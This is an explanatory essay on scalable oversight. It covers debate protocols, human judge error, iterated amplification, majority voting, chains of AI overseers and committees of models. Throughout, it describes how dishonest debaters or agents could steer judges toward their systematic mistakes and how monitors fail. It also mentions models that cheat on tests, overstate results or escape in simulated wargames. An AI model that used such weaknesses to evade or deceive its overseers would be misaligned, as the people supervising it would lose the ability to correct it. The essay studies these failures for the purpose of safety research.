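In the experiments in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025), better debaters didn't defeat the judge more often, at least on questions about common misconceptions, while better judges did improve the results. One would expect this if both sides of a debate get stronger together and their efforts cancel, but it gives no assurance about a debate in which only the dishonest side gets stronger. Engels and colleagues note that models may also be better at arguing for some positions than for others, whether or not those positions are true. If so, even two identical debaters would be unequal once they took opposing sides.

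The inequality is also hard to measure, because accuracy on the questions reflects only part of what a debater needs. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) observes that a debater assigned the false side has to build evidence for that side and argue consistently against what it knows. This should handicap the debater, and debate relies on that handicap, but it exists only if the debater knows its side is false. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) raises the case of a debater that sincerely believes the wrong answer and can defend it as well as its opponent defends the right one. Such errors should be common on questions at the edge of what the models know.

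A direct test of the equal-ability premise would have a weaker model argue the correct side against a stronger one, widen the ability gap step by step, and record the gap at which the correct side stops winning. The theorems suggest that this gap will depend heavily on the debate's rules. Under doubly-efficient debate, a weaker honest model should keep winning as long as it can do the task, but in a free-form debate before a judge who favors long answers, it might start losing at a very small gap.

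## The judge: what share of human judgments must be right

A debater with the truth on its side can still lose if the judge gets the final question wrong. The theorems on debate rule this out by treating the human judge as an *oracle*, a black box that answers each question in a fixed number of steps. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) point out in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that the proofs take human judgments as defining what is correct, so the judge can't be mistaken, although a debater can still lie about what the judge would say.

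Debate works only if at least one of the two debaters is honest and a large enough share of the human judgments are right. The second condition is easy to miss because it isn't in the rules of the game. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues argue that researchers have examined human judgments remarkably little, although every stage of training and supervising AI systems depends on them.

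### The person at the end of the argument

In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving (2025) treats the whole tree of sub-questions behind a debate as one long computation, M, in which people answer the questions at the ends of the branches. Running all of M would give a safe answer but require far too many human judgments, so a debate follows only one path through it. Irving represents human judgment as a function, H, that takes a question and returns a probability for each possible answer.

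The scheme's safety then depends on M giving a safe answer when real people supply the judgments. In a separate comment, Irving notes that if people are systematically biased, the full computation may be unsafe even if debate reproduces it faithfully.

Random errors are fairly easy to handle. If each person is right 70% of the time, independently of the others, the majority vote of 21 people is right about 97% of the time. But if most people share a misconception, asking more of them only makes the majority more likely to be wrong. M then has to reach its conclusion through different questions, which Irving considers a demanding requirement.

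Debate also makes each judgment matter more. Brown-Cohen and colleagues count it as an advantage that the judge checks only one disputed step, but if the judge gets that step wrong, no other judgment can outweigh the mistake.

### Wrong on at most a fraction ε

Irving proposes a weaker assumption, Claim G, under which H is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from μ, a probability distribution that describes how often each question comes up. Nobody knows which questions people get wrong, though Irving hopes to deal separately with any errors whose location is known. Claim G allows everyone to make the same mistake on the same question, provided that such questions are rare under μ.

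To make use of this assumption, Irving gives Bob, who is trying to refute Alice's claim, an extra power:

- Bob chooses a set of questions to reject. When the debate reaches one of them, he may replace the human answer with any answer he likes.
- The set may cover at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from μ.

If both debaters have unlimited computing power, the game has an equilibrium in which Alice can win if and only if she has an argument that is robust to an ε-fraction of errors. If Alice wins whatever Bob chooses, she wins even when he picks exactly the questions that people get wrong and fills in the right answers, so her claim would also convince a judge who made no mistakes. For example, if she defends a false claim that relies on a common misunderstanding of statistical significance, Bob wins by correcting the answers to the questions about significance.

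Bob can also replace right answers with wrong ones, so a true claim loses if it depends on a few judgments that he can reject. The protection depends on Bob too, since a dishonest Bob can leave people's errors in place and an honest one with limited ability may not find them. Irving expects the rule to cover only sets of errors that have a short description if the debaters are limited. He thinks something useful would remain, but isn't confident.

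Bob also can't list every possible question. Irving therefore freezes a copy of Bob, called Cliff, after Bob has seen the main question. Cliff says whether to reject each question, then returns to the same frozen state, so his choices can't shift during the debate. To check that he stays within the limit, one draws questions from μ and counts how many he rejects. If ε is 1%, he should reject at most about ten in a thousand. This check needs no human judgments. However, Cliff has to work out his whole strategy before the debate starts, and Irving doesn't know how to let him build it gradually.

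### Ordinary questions and the questions debaters choose

Claim G means little until someone specifies μ. Irving distinguishes a natural distribution, such as the questions people normally receive, from the induced distribution, the questions at the ends of debates between trained debaters. The two can be very different, because training rewards a dishonest Alice for breaking up her claim so that its false parts end in questions that people misjudge, even if nobody intended it.

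In the following invented example, people are wrong on about 1% of ordinary questions, and most of their errors are about whether a correlation has some other cause.

| Kind of question | Share of ordinary questions | Share of questions at the ends of debates | How often people are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could this correlation have another cause? | 2% | 80% | 45% |
| Everything else | 98% | 20% | 0.1% |
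| Overall error rate | 1% | 36% | |

The error rate has gone from 1% to 36%, even though nobody has become worse at judging. If no question becomes more than k times as common as before, the error rate can rise at most k-fold. Here k is 40, so the error rate can't exceed 40%. But debaters who can predict individual mistakes could bring it close to 100% by picking, within the first row, only the questions that people get wrong.

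One could instead define μ as the induced distribution. Irving notes that this distribution is always available because it can be observed in the trained debaters' behaviour, whereas the natural distribution may be unknown. But Claim G then becomes the much stronger assumption that people are nearly always right on the questions that debaters have learned to ask them. A scheme could also abstain when debates lead to unfamiliar kinds of question, if its users can do without those answers.

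### Wei Dai's objections

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for early work on digital money, raised two difficulties in reply to Irving's post. The first is how to decide on a value for ε. Irving wants an assumption that experiments can verify, but many important questions have no known right answers to compare with people's judgments.

On some questions, a team with more expertise and time will give more accurate answers, so Irving suggests comparing its answers with ordinary judgments. This gives some information about ε if μ is known, though he admits that knowing μ is hard. Alternatively, developers could raise ε until the scheme stops making useful progress, then lower it a little. Irving says this option "isn't amazing" but expects that people will have to set several safety parameters this way.

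Neither answer is enough to establish how often people judge wrongly. The comparison misses every error that the expert team shares. If ordinary judges are wrong on 5% of questions, and the team makes the same mistakes on 3%, the two disagree on only 2%. The comparison also takes a lot of work. Even if the team were never wrong, it would have to check about 300 judgments and find no errors to show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%. The second approach finds the largest ε that the developers can tolerate, but people's real error rate may be higher.

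Dai also asked which arguments can survive an ε-fraction of errors. He offered a pessimistic analogy from computing, where no general method can tell whether a program will eventually stop. Suppose an oracle answers such questions, and Alice and Bob debate whether one program stops. Bob can reject every oracle answer that bears on this program as an error, because those answers concern a tiny fraction of all programs. Alice then loses unless she can prove her claim without the oracle. Irving's reply addressed ε but not this analogy.

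The analogy seems to apply well beyond computing. Suppose μ covers a million questions equally and ε is 1%, so Bob may reject 10,000 of them. If everything relevant to Alice's claim fits into 500 questions, Bob can reject them all. If μ covers only those 500, he can reject just five, and Alice has a fair chance. But Claim G must then hold for those 500 questions, which a low error rate across the million doesn't show. Narrowing μ therefore makes the protocol more useful but the assumption harder to believe.

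In another comment on the post, Roger Dearnaley objected that a single error rate is too crude. People make more mistakes when they are ill, tired, rushed or out of their depth, and many of those mistakes are close to random. Flattery and other manipulation produce errors in a predictable direction, and these are the errors a dishonest debater can use.

### One prover and a few hundred spot checks

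The proposal by Chen and colleagues to drop the second debater also relies on a fraction called ε, but defines it differently. One AI system, the prover, carries out a long computation that includes many human judgments, and then must convince a verifier that the result is right. The computation is *ε-robust* if changing up to a fraction ε of the answers it receives never changes its result. This ε is a fraction of the questions in the computation itself, and its definition does not involve μ.

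For example, suppose a company has 10,000 complaints and wants to know whether more than half are justified. If 6,000 are justified, someone would have to change 1,000 answers, or 10%, to alter the conclusion. (The definition requires robustness on every possible input, so one would have to exclude counts that come out nearly even.) In the most efficient version of the protocol:

1. The prover does the whole computation and records every question and answer. It then sends the verifier a short code, computed from the record, that commits it to that record.
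2. Using a standard cryptographic method, it proves that the recorded answers lead to the result it claims.
3. The verifier picks 2/ε entries at random and asks the oracle, here a person, each of those questions. A single mismatch means rejection.

With ε at 1%, the person answers 200 questions. If more than 1% of the recorded answers are false, the chance that all 200 checks miss them is at most 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. With 500 checks, it falls below 1%. If at most 1% are false, robustness guarantees that the result is still right. The number of checks depends only on ε, so it would be the same for ten million complaints.

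This version assumes a prover with limited computing power, because an unlimited one could forge the commitment. Chen and colleagues also have versions that withstand an unlimited prover. If the questions come in stages, with later ones depending on earlier answers, the number of checks in those versions grows roughly in proportion to the number of stages.

Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved in 2025 that no protocol of this kind can work for every computation. Suppose the result is whether the number of justified complaints is odd. One false answer reverses the result, and 200 random checks out of 10,000 have only a 2% chance of finding the false answer, so the verifier would have to check nearly everything. An honest second debater who knew where the false answer was could point to it. Without a second debater, the scheme needs an assumption about the task instead. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero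 Knowledge?* (2026) builds on the same impossibility result to rule out certain proofs that would hide the prover's evidence from the verifier.

Chen and colleagues think robustness is a natural assumption when the oracle is human, for the same reason that sensitivity-based debate can reject fragile arguments. They suggest that redundancy could make many tasks robust, for instance by rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority answer. Asking more people protects against random slips, but not against a prover who can choose where to put the false answers. In one of their examples, a legal contract, every passage has to be correct. With 200 passages and one judgment on each, a single false answer, or 0.5% of the total, can change the verdict. With five people judging each passage, three false answers out of 1,000, or 0.3%, are enough. Chen and colleagues leave open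 how to formalise redundancy and which real tasks are robust.

Their other positive result needs no robustness and only one query, but the oracle's answers must follow a low-degree polynomial, a simple kind of formula. Although a database can be put into this form, nobody has shown that human judgment has it.

### When the person checking makes mistakes

The spot checks compare the prover's record with what people say, so they can't detect errors that people make. A robust computation can tolerate some of these errors, but they count towards the same limit as the prover's lies. Suppose a computation tolerates 1% false answers and people are wrong on 0.8% of its questions. The prover's lies must then stay below 0.2%, and enforcing this takes 1,000 checks instead of the 200 needed if people made no errors.

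Inconsistent human judgments also cause problems. In the protocol, the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question. If people instead disagreed with an honest prover's record 2% of the time, at random, the prover would pass 200 checks in a row less than 2% of the time. A practical version would have to allow some mismatches, and a dishonest prover could exploit that.

Zhang and colleagues include human error in their model. A person questions one AI system in rounds, accepts its claim after enough passed checks, and rejects it at the first failed check. They assume limits on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out a check incorrectly. These limits let them bound the chance of ever accepting a false claim, whatever the AI system does. The chance of accepting a true claim is at least the product, over all rounds, of the chance that the system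 answers adequately and the person checks correctly. If the chance of both is 98% per round, the guaranteed chance of acceptance is about 82% for ten rounds and 36% for fifty.

Smaller checks help if they are easier by enough to make up for there being more of them. In one example from Zhang and colleagues, a conference organiser checks randomly chosen schedule entries for clashes, and comparing two entries is easy. The limits on error have to come from the application, though, and Zhang and colleagues tested the procedure only with AI systems in the human role. They also cite a 2020 experiment in which Saunders and colleagues showed each judge only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their views on individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

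### What experiments on human judges found

*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat et al., 2026) tested how well people check an AI system that they know is usually right. In the study, 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom each answered 48 two-choice questions on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation into Lojban, an invented language. For each question, participants gave a first estimate, read an answer from GPT-4, and then spent about 20 minutes researching online without AI tools. They knew that GPT-4's answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". In fact, 75% were correct. Half the participants also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, to guide their research.

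The group with the list was right 73% of the time and the group without it 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. Accepting every answer from GPT-4 would have scored 75%. Participants were more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when it was wrong. Some explained that they had found nothing to contradict the answer and took this as support. Their confidence rose less when the answer was wrong, so the research helped somewhat.

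The list was a weak form of help, since experts thought that only 39% of its questions would lead a non-expert towards the right answer. *Confirmation bias* (2025), an extended version of the study, reports that confidence in wrong answers also rose among participants who earned a $15 bonus for each correct answer. Ten more people worked without any AI answer. They were right 73% of the time, and two of them did better than all 106 participants in the main experiment, but the group is too small to show that seeing the AI's answer did harm.

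The extended version also describes an earlier experiment that is closer to Irving's concern about steering. Each of 192 people discussed four questions with an older model, GPT-3.5, whose initial answer was wrong on exactly one of the four. Overall, people answered wrongly 29% of the time. But on the question where the model's initial answer was wrong, only 72 of the 192 people answered correctly, an error rate of 62.5%. The model hadn't chosen those questions to mislead anyone, but a dishonest debater who could recognise them would have a judge who was wrong more often than not.

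Half of these people had first read the model's arguments for both possible answers, much like in a one-round debate. Their overall accuracy was not significantly higher than the others', but in an exploratory analysis they did better when the model was wrong, which fits what debate is supposed to do.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, a study of 507 human judges, gives better evidence for debate. The researchers chose little-known scientific and technological topics and arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about their topic. Each judge read one debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, whereas hearing a single adviser argue for one answer did not improve it. Combining several judges' weighted votes raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Debate can therefore correct a mistaken judge,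 but judges in the single-judge experiment were still wrong about 42% of the time.

These error rates are far above the 1% in the examples, but they aren't estimates of ε, because the judges were mostly laypeople deciding whole questions that researchers had chosen to be difficult. In the theory, a person answers a much smaller question at the end of a long debate, and may be an expert. The experiments do show that a judge's errors can cluster where the AI system is wrong, which can't be seen from an average error rate.

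An earlier study by Bowman and colleagues (2022) had seemed more encouraging, because people talking with a model did better than either the people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed its transcripts and found that longer questioning didn't seem to help. On factual questions, conversations that ended in a right answer averaged 4.5 human turns, against 5.6 for those that ended in a wrong one. People may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer on the rest, a strategy that no longer beats the model alone once the model can correctly answer every question they can.

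### Errors that training can seek out

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), including Irving, argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that errors of judgment are systematic in AI safety research, one of the main areas where developers hope to use these schemes. They focus on "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. People can judge some tasks well without clear criteria. For example, they reliably recognise a bus in a picture, though it is hard to define what makes the picture show one. Judging what an experiment on a small model implies about a much more capable one is harder, and experts may disagree or all be wrong.

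Their historical example is the luminiferous aether, a substance that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed, with little evidence, carried light waves. Further experiments and new theory eventually corrected the mistake. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that safety research can rely on the same process, because the first clear sign of an error might be the release of a dangerous system.

Claim G allows systematic errors if they are rare under μ. Optimisation pressure, as Bowkis and colleagues call it, is the greater threat. Training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves those they miss. This shift from a natural to an induced distribution can happen even if every participant is honest. AI systems may also make mistakes that no human colleague would, so reviewers don't think to look for them. For instance, a system might name a file "scheming_test.py", which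 would reveal to the model under test that it is being tested.

Even when the work is broken into parts, someone still has to judge, for example, how much a particular experiment reveals about whether the next model is secretly pursuing goals of its own. Existing protocols assume that one person can answer each question clearly and correctly. They also have no good way to combine uncertain answers that may all be wrong for the same reason. Suppose ten papers each suggest that a model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being misleading. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are misleading is about one in ten million. If all ten rest on one assumption that has a 20% chance of being false, that chance is 20%. A judge could assess each paper's uncertainty correctly and still be far too confident that the model is safe, by treating the errors as independent.

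Bowkis and colleagues support their case with history and with examples of current models cheating on tests or overstating their results, many of which are still fairly easy to catch. They don't measure how often reviewers are wrong. They accept that decomposition is useful whenever the parts are easier to judge than the whole, but leave open how far this holds for safety research. They suggest testing this on tasks that experts can judge and non-experts can't. The experts' answers would show how often the non-experts go wrong with and without a given scheme.

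## Recursive oversight: every link in the chain must hold

Recursive oversight also relies on breaking hard questions into easier ones. AI systems answer most of the parts, and developers use the combined answers to train the next, stronger system. This training may carry a mistake in one answer into a system that later helps with the judging.

### How one system trains the next

The best-known version is *iterated amplification*. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes a human expert, H, who works with several copies of an AI system, X. To answer a hard question, H asks X a series of subquestions and then writes a final answer. X learns to imitate these answers. At first X answers at random, so H can manage only questions that need no help. Once X can answer those, H can use its help to answer slightly harder ones, which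 X then learns to answer too. If all goes well, X ends up behaving roughly like an "exponentially large team of copies of H".

Christiano and his co-authors tried this on five algorithmic puzzles, such as finding the distance between two points in a network. X learned almost as fast as a model trained on the correct answers. X needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split up a question, while the other model needed tens of millions of correct answers. However, a hand-written program replaced H, so the results don't show whether people can break up real questions, or what happens if they sometimes do it badly.

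The same arrangement can be used for inspection. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a scheme in which a person with access to the current model inspects it at intervals during training. In *nested oversight*, a trusted system checks a stronger one. If the stronger system passes, it becomes the trusted checker for an even stronger one.

A chain of checks holds only if every check works. A later check is unlikely to repair an earlier failure, because a dishonest system that gets through becomes the next checker and can approve others like itself. For a chain of ten independent checks to hold 95% of the time, each check must work about 99.5% of the time.

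### Ten decisions at 1% risk each

In 2016, Paul Christiano gave an example of how amplification compounds errors. Suppose an agent makes a bad decision 1% of the time, and a team combines ten of its decisions, any one of which can ruin the result. The team then fails about 10% of the time. If a new agent learns to imitate the team and the process repeats, failure soon becomes almost certain. Christiano's remedy, *reliability amplification*, adds a step between rounds that makes the agents fail less often but also makes them somewhat less capable.

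In this step, three agents discuss what to do and each proposes an action. Each agent then votes for every proposal it approves of. The proposal with the most votes wins, and ties are broken at random. Suppose each agent is independently adversarial with probability e and otherwise honest.

- The chance that at least two are adversarial is about 3e². They can then outvote the honest agent. If e is 1%, this happens about 0.03% of the time.
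- The chance that exactly one is adversarial is about 3e, or 3%. Picking one of the three proposals at random would then select the bad one a third of the time, so the overall failure rate would still be about 1%.

The vote therefore helps only if the two honest agents can recognise a bad proposal more often than chance. If they always can, the failure rate falls from e to 3e² − 2e³, which is on the order of e². The chain relies on at least two of the three agents being honest in every vote.

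Errors compound less if the overseer only scores the agent's actions and training follows the average score. If scores range from 0 to 1, an overseer that fails 1% of the time changes the average by at most 0.01. Christiano argues that the agent should still avoid very bad actions if training works well enough.

### What the vote requires of the agents

Running a calculation three times and taking the majority result works because there is only one right answer, but an open question may have many. Christiano imagines agents that pick at random among 99 good answers and one bad one. If the honest agents can't settle on one of the good answers, nothing distinguishes the bad one from the others, and the failure rate stays at 1%.

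Long projects make agreement harder still. Choosing one agent's first move may commit the group to a plan that only that agent understands, so the others can't continue if that agent later fails. The agents need a shared plan that any of them could continue.

The agents also need to be roughly equal in ability. If two honest people and a malicious superintelligence held a vote, the superintelligence would probably dominate the discussion. Even if the people rejected its proposal, it could swing the choice between their two proposals towards one with a flaw too subtle for them to notice. Copies of one model are roughly equal in ability, but they are also the most likely to fail together.

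### Questions on which every agent fails

The calculation also assumes that failures don't concentrate on particular questions. Suppose two agents each fail 1% of the time overall. The first has a 1% chance of failing on any question, so a majority vote among three copies reduces its failure rate to 0.03%. The second always fails on the same 1% of questions, so voting leaves its failure rate at 1%. Voting also raises the error rate on questions that each copy usually gets wrong, for example from 70% to 78%, just as it does when most human judges share a misconception. An adversary that can find such questions would ask only those.

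Christiano proposed *security amplification* for this problem. It aims to make bad inputs harder to find, since an input that nobody can find does little damage. His suggested method, *meta-execution*, divides an input among many copies of the agent so that no copy sees all of it.

In one of his examples, an agent fails whenever it reads the phrase "not playing solitaire". Under meta-execution, a separate copy handles each word and answers other copies' questions about it, so perhaps no copy sees the whole phrase. An attacker would have to get the copies to put the phrase together themselves, and the copies could vary their wording at random to make this harder.

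The method is less convincing for arguments that persuade people for bad reasons, because some copy eventually has to evaluate the argument. The copies could review how the argument persuaded them, but a bad argument might survive that review and every later one. Christiano found it hard to think of a plausible example of such an argument. He later concluded that meta-execution can't work on its own, although he still considered the general approach plausible. Even a successful version would remove only the weaknesses that a model inherits from people, not those that training introduces.

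### When errors shrink and when they grow

Whether voting can offset amplification depends on the starting error rate. In an invented example, each round of amplification multiplies the error rate x by ten to give y, and a three-way vote with perfect recognition then turns y into 3y² − 2y³. One full round therefore turns x into 300x² − 2,000x³. The error rate shrinks if it starts below about 0.34%, stays the same at that value, and grows if it starts above it.

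| After round | Error rate, starting at 0.3% | Error rate, starting at 0.4% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.26% | 0.47% |
| 2 | 0.21% | 0.63% |
| 3 | 0.13% | 1.2% |
| 4 | 0.05% | 3.7% |
| 5 | 0.007% | 31% |

After a sixth round, the first system fails about once in a million times and the second fails almost every time. An agent that starts with an error rate of 1%, as in Christiano's example, is above the threshold. A vote before the first round would cut that rate to 0.03%. With that extra vote, the starting agent can fail up to 3.4% of the time.

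If honest agents recognise bad proposals only some of the time, a vote may cut the error rate by a constant factor, such as half, instead of squaring it. If each round of amplification increases the error rate tenfold, offsetting that takes an average of 3.3 halving votes per round, however low the starting rate. Each vote also reduces the agents' ability, so the process makes progress only if each vote removes less than about 30% of the ability that the round of amplification adds.

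Shared errors have a similar effect. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) assumes that all the agents are right or wrong together with probability ρ, and otherwise err independently. Voting then leaves an error rate at least ρ times the original. If ρ is 5%, the threshold in the tenfold example falls from 0.34% to about 0.18%. If ρ is 10% or more, errors grow from any starting point.

*State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) measured correlations between open-weight models from different families, using a different statistical model. For agents that are wrong 20% of the time, even an unlimited number of votes would leave between 21% and 90% of a single agent's error rate. Rarer errors can be easier to remove: for agents that are wrong 10% of the time, the same statistical model gives a range of about 4% to 82%. Voting could offset a tenfold increase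 at the low end of that range, but would barely help at the high end.

### Fewer traitors are enough in a hierarchy

Oversight chains often pass only a conclusion from one level to the next. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) compares nine workers who vote directly with nine workers split into three groups, where each group's lead passes on only the majority verdict. If each worker is independently wrong 10% of the time, the paper's formulas give an error rate of 0.09% for the direct vote and 0.23% for the hierarchy. The difference disappears if the leads pass on the vote counts.

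An adversary that can choose which workers to corrupt gains more from the hierarchy. It needs five of the nine to win a direct vote but only four in the hierarchy, two in each of two groups. Each extra layer of three-way votes multiplies the required share by two thirds. With five layers, 32 corrupt workers out of 243, or 13%, can determine the final verdict. A large honest majority therefore protects the verdict only if the dishonest workers are spread out.

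### Von Neumann's unreliable circuits

John von Neumann studied almost the same recursion for machines with unreliable parts, in lectures he gave in 1952 and published in 1956 as *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*. His basic part is a gate that reports the majority of its three inputs but gives the wrong output with probability ε. Von Neumann shows that if the three inputs should be identical and each is independently wrong with probability η, the output is wrong with probability ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³).

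Unlike Christiano's vote, the formula includes a chance, ε, that the voting mechanism itself fails. If ε is one sixth or more, repeated voting drives the error rate towards one half, where the output carries no information. If ε is smaller, voting can keep the error rate slightly above ε, but never below it.

A useful circuit also has to calculate, and the gates that calculate may each take three inputs that are supposed to differ. A mistake in any input can spoil the output, so the error rate can triple. Von Neumann's full construction alternates these calculations with votes, much as Christiano alternates capability and reliability. The construction needs ε to be below 0.73%, and keeping the final error rate at 2% requires an ε of 0.41%. The requirement is stricter if the error rate can grow tenfold instead of threefold. In the example above, if whatever takes the vote fails more than about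 once in 1,200 votes, the error rate grows however low it starts.

The 0.73% figure is specific to this construction, while one sixth is a firmer limit for three-input gates. Evans and Schulman (2003), in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise of k-Input Gates for Reliable Computation*, found the exact threshold for a class of circuits whose gates have any odd number of inputs. *Odds Law* (2026) extends the idea to problem-solving, where the threshold applies to the verifier's quality, measured by how much more likely it is to accept a right answer than a wrong one.

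Von Neumann considered his construction impractical because each extra layer roughly triples the number of parts, so 20 layers would need about 3.5 billion times as many. Iterated amplification avoids this growth by training a single agent to imitate each team. But if the new agent learns a mistake, all three of its copies will have it. Von Neumann's proof requires the three inputs to fail independently, which he ensured by building each one from separate parts.

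### A million steps without an error

A long chain can hold if its steps are simple enough. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used a small language model to solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. For each move, fresh copies of the model received the strategy, the previous move and the current position. The system collected answers until one led every other by three votes.

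If each answer is right with probability p and all the wrong answers agree, requiring a lead of k votes selects the right move with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ). With one error per thousand answers, a two-vote lead gives a 35% chance of getting every move right. A three-vote lead raises that to 99.9%, and the system made no mistakes.

*Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) proves a related result for chains that fail if a single error goes uncorrected. The number of samples needed at each step grows only with the logarithm of the chain's length. If the right answer is 50 percentage points more likely than any of ten wrong ones, and the acceptable failure rate for the whole chain is 1%, the paper's formula shows that 111 samples per step are enough for 1,000 steps, and 166 for a million.

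Both results require that the samples be independent and that the right answer be more likely than any wrong one at every step. Even in the puzzle, the first two votes were both wrong more often than they would have been if the samples were independent. Meyerson and colleagues reduced these shared errors by discarding answers that were too long or badly formatted, and one move still took 18 rounds of voting. The puzzle also has a known strategy and a single correct next move, and none of the copies was trying to make the vote fail, but an overseer judging a stronger system can't count on any of these conditions.

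### Measuring a chain of overseers

Engels and colleagues estimated how well a chain would hold against systems that do try to defeat it. They made language models play games in which one side acts as the overseer and the other as an adversary, and gave each model a separate Elo rating for each role. Elo ratings come from chess and turn a difference in skill into a chance of winning. If the overseer's rating is G and the adversary's is H, the overseer wins with probability

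1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

An overseer with the same rating as its opponent wins 50% of the time, and one rated 400 points lower wins about 9% of the time. Engels and colleagues measured general ability with scores from Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of models, and fitted lines showing how skill in each role rises with it. They then divided the gap in general ability between the first overseer and the final system into n equal steps, calculated the overseer's chance of winning at each step, and multiplied the n probabilities.

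Extra steps narrow the gap at each check but add chances to fail. If the total gap is 800 points and skill in both roles rises one for one with general ability, the formula gives the following results.

| Number of steps | Overseer has an 800-point advantage at equal general ability | Overseer has no advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 83% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 88% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 85% | 0.01% |

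The chain is useful only if overseeing is easier than evading oversight for systems of the same general ability. Engels and colleagues prove that without this advantage, a single step is best in this model, even when it is very unlikely to succeed.

They applied the method to four games, using the best number of steps for each and a gap of 400 points in general ability.

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success of the whole chain |
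|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers identify the secret killer in their group through discussion and votes | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge picks the correct side after three rounds of argument | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | A reviewer spots hidden behaviour in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A monitor stops an AI system from escaping in a simulated company, with a third model as referee | 9.4% |

The debate result looks much better than the others, but a judge would be right half the time by guessing. Success falls further as the final system becomes stronger.

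These percentages are rough projections. The models' scores ranged only from 1103 to 1377, so the results for a 400-point gap depend on extending the fitted lines. Engels and colleagues tested only single steps, then multiplied the results as if the steps were independent. They also note that prompting a model to deceive is less realistic than training it to do so. In the code game, more capable models produced working backdoors more often, but those backdoors were no harder to detect.

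The estimates also treat every new system as an adversary. If only one new system in ten is adversarial, and each check catches an adversary half the time, a step fails 5% of the time and a chain of five steps holds about 77% of the time. To claim this better figure, a developer needs evidence that nine systems out of ten are honest, and that one dishonest system doesn't make the next more likely to be dishonest.

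### Evidence from newer models

Most of these games took place between February and April 2025, and the highest-rated model was a version of GPT-4o. No one seems to have published a repeat of the four games with current models, although later work is relevant to some of the assumptions.

*The Oversight Gap* (2026) casts doubt on the assumption that better models make better overseers. It tested nine models as monitors deciding when to block an action. Even with the clearest signal, their scores were 30 to 49 percentage points below the best possible, which a 20-line program achieved. The study found no link between general capability and the size of the shortfall, though with nine models it could have detected only a strong one. Several frontier models were among the worst because they gave the same verdict whatever the signal. When the instructions specified what to compare, the models scored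 almost perfectly. Skill at oversight may therefore depend heavily on knowing what to look for, and an overseer facing an unfamiliar kind of deception lacks that knowledge.

Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let monitors catch frontier models are weakening, some faster than they had expected. An overseer's rating against older models may therefore overstate its chances against newer ones.

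Developers have so far made little use of long chains. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no documented case of a frontier laboratory using scalable oversight protocols in production. Developers now typically have one frontier model monitor another, as UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes. This single link, often between systems of similar ability, avoids compounding errors over many steps, but it requires a powerful monitor that no earlier link has shown to be honest.

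## Committees of models: a safe majority, or a safe few

Developers who can't show that any one model is honest may turn to a committee. The classic argument for committees concerns juries. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, showed that a large group voting by majority is almost certain to be right, given three premises:

- **Competence.** Each member is right with the same probability p, which is above one half.
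- **Independence.** Learning that one member is right doesn't change the chance that another is.
- **A common question.** Everyone chooses between the same two answers, and one of them is correct however the group votes.

The chance of a correct majority then rises with the size of the group (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches 100%. If each member is right 70% of the time, a majority of three is right 78% of the time, a majority of five 84%, and a majority of eleven 92%. If each member is right less than half the time, as on questions where most human judges share a misconception, a larger group is more likely to be wrong.

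The first two premises are hard to satisfy together. Jurors hear the same witnesses, so a lying witness makes all of them more likely to err. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), treating each set of shared circumstances separately can restore independence, but competence then fails because some circumstances mislead nearly everyone. Dietrich and Spiekermann's handbook chapter, also titled *Jury Theorems*, therefore assumes only that members tend to be competent, and its result is weaker. Suppose each member is right 90% of the time on four questions out of five, and 10% of the time on the fifth, misleading one. A single member is right 74% of the time and a committee of three 78%, but no committee of any size exceeds 80%.

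Discussion doesn't necessarily help either. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026) found that deliberation improved accuracy in groups of different models but not in groups made up of copies of the same model.

### Members who want the wrong answer

The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Condorcet jury theorem* explains that Condorcet's jurors all wish to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and differ only in their opinion of the accused. Their errors are random, so correct votes tend to offset them. A dishonest member's errors are not random, and correct votes can't be relied on to offset them.

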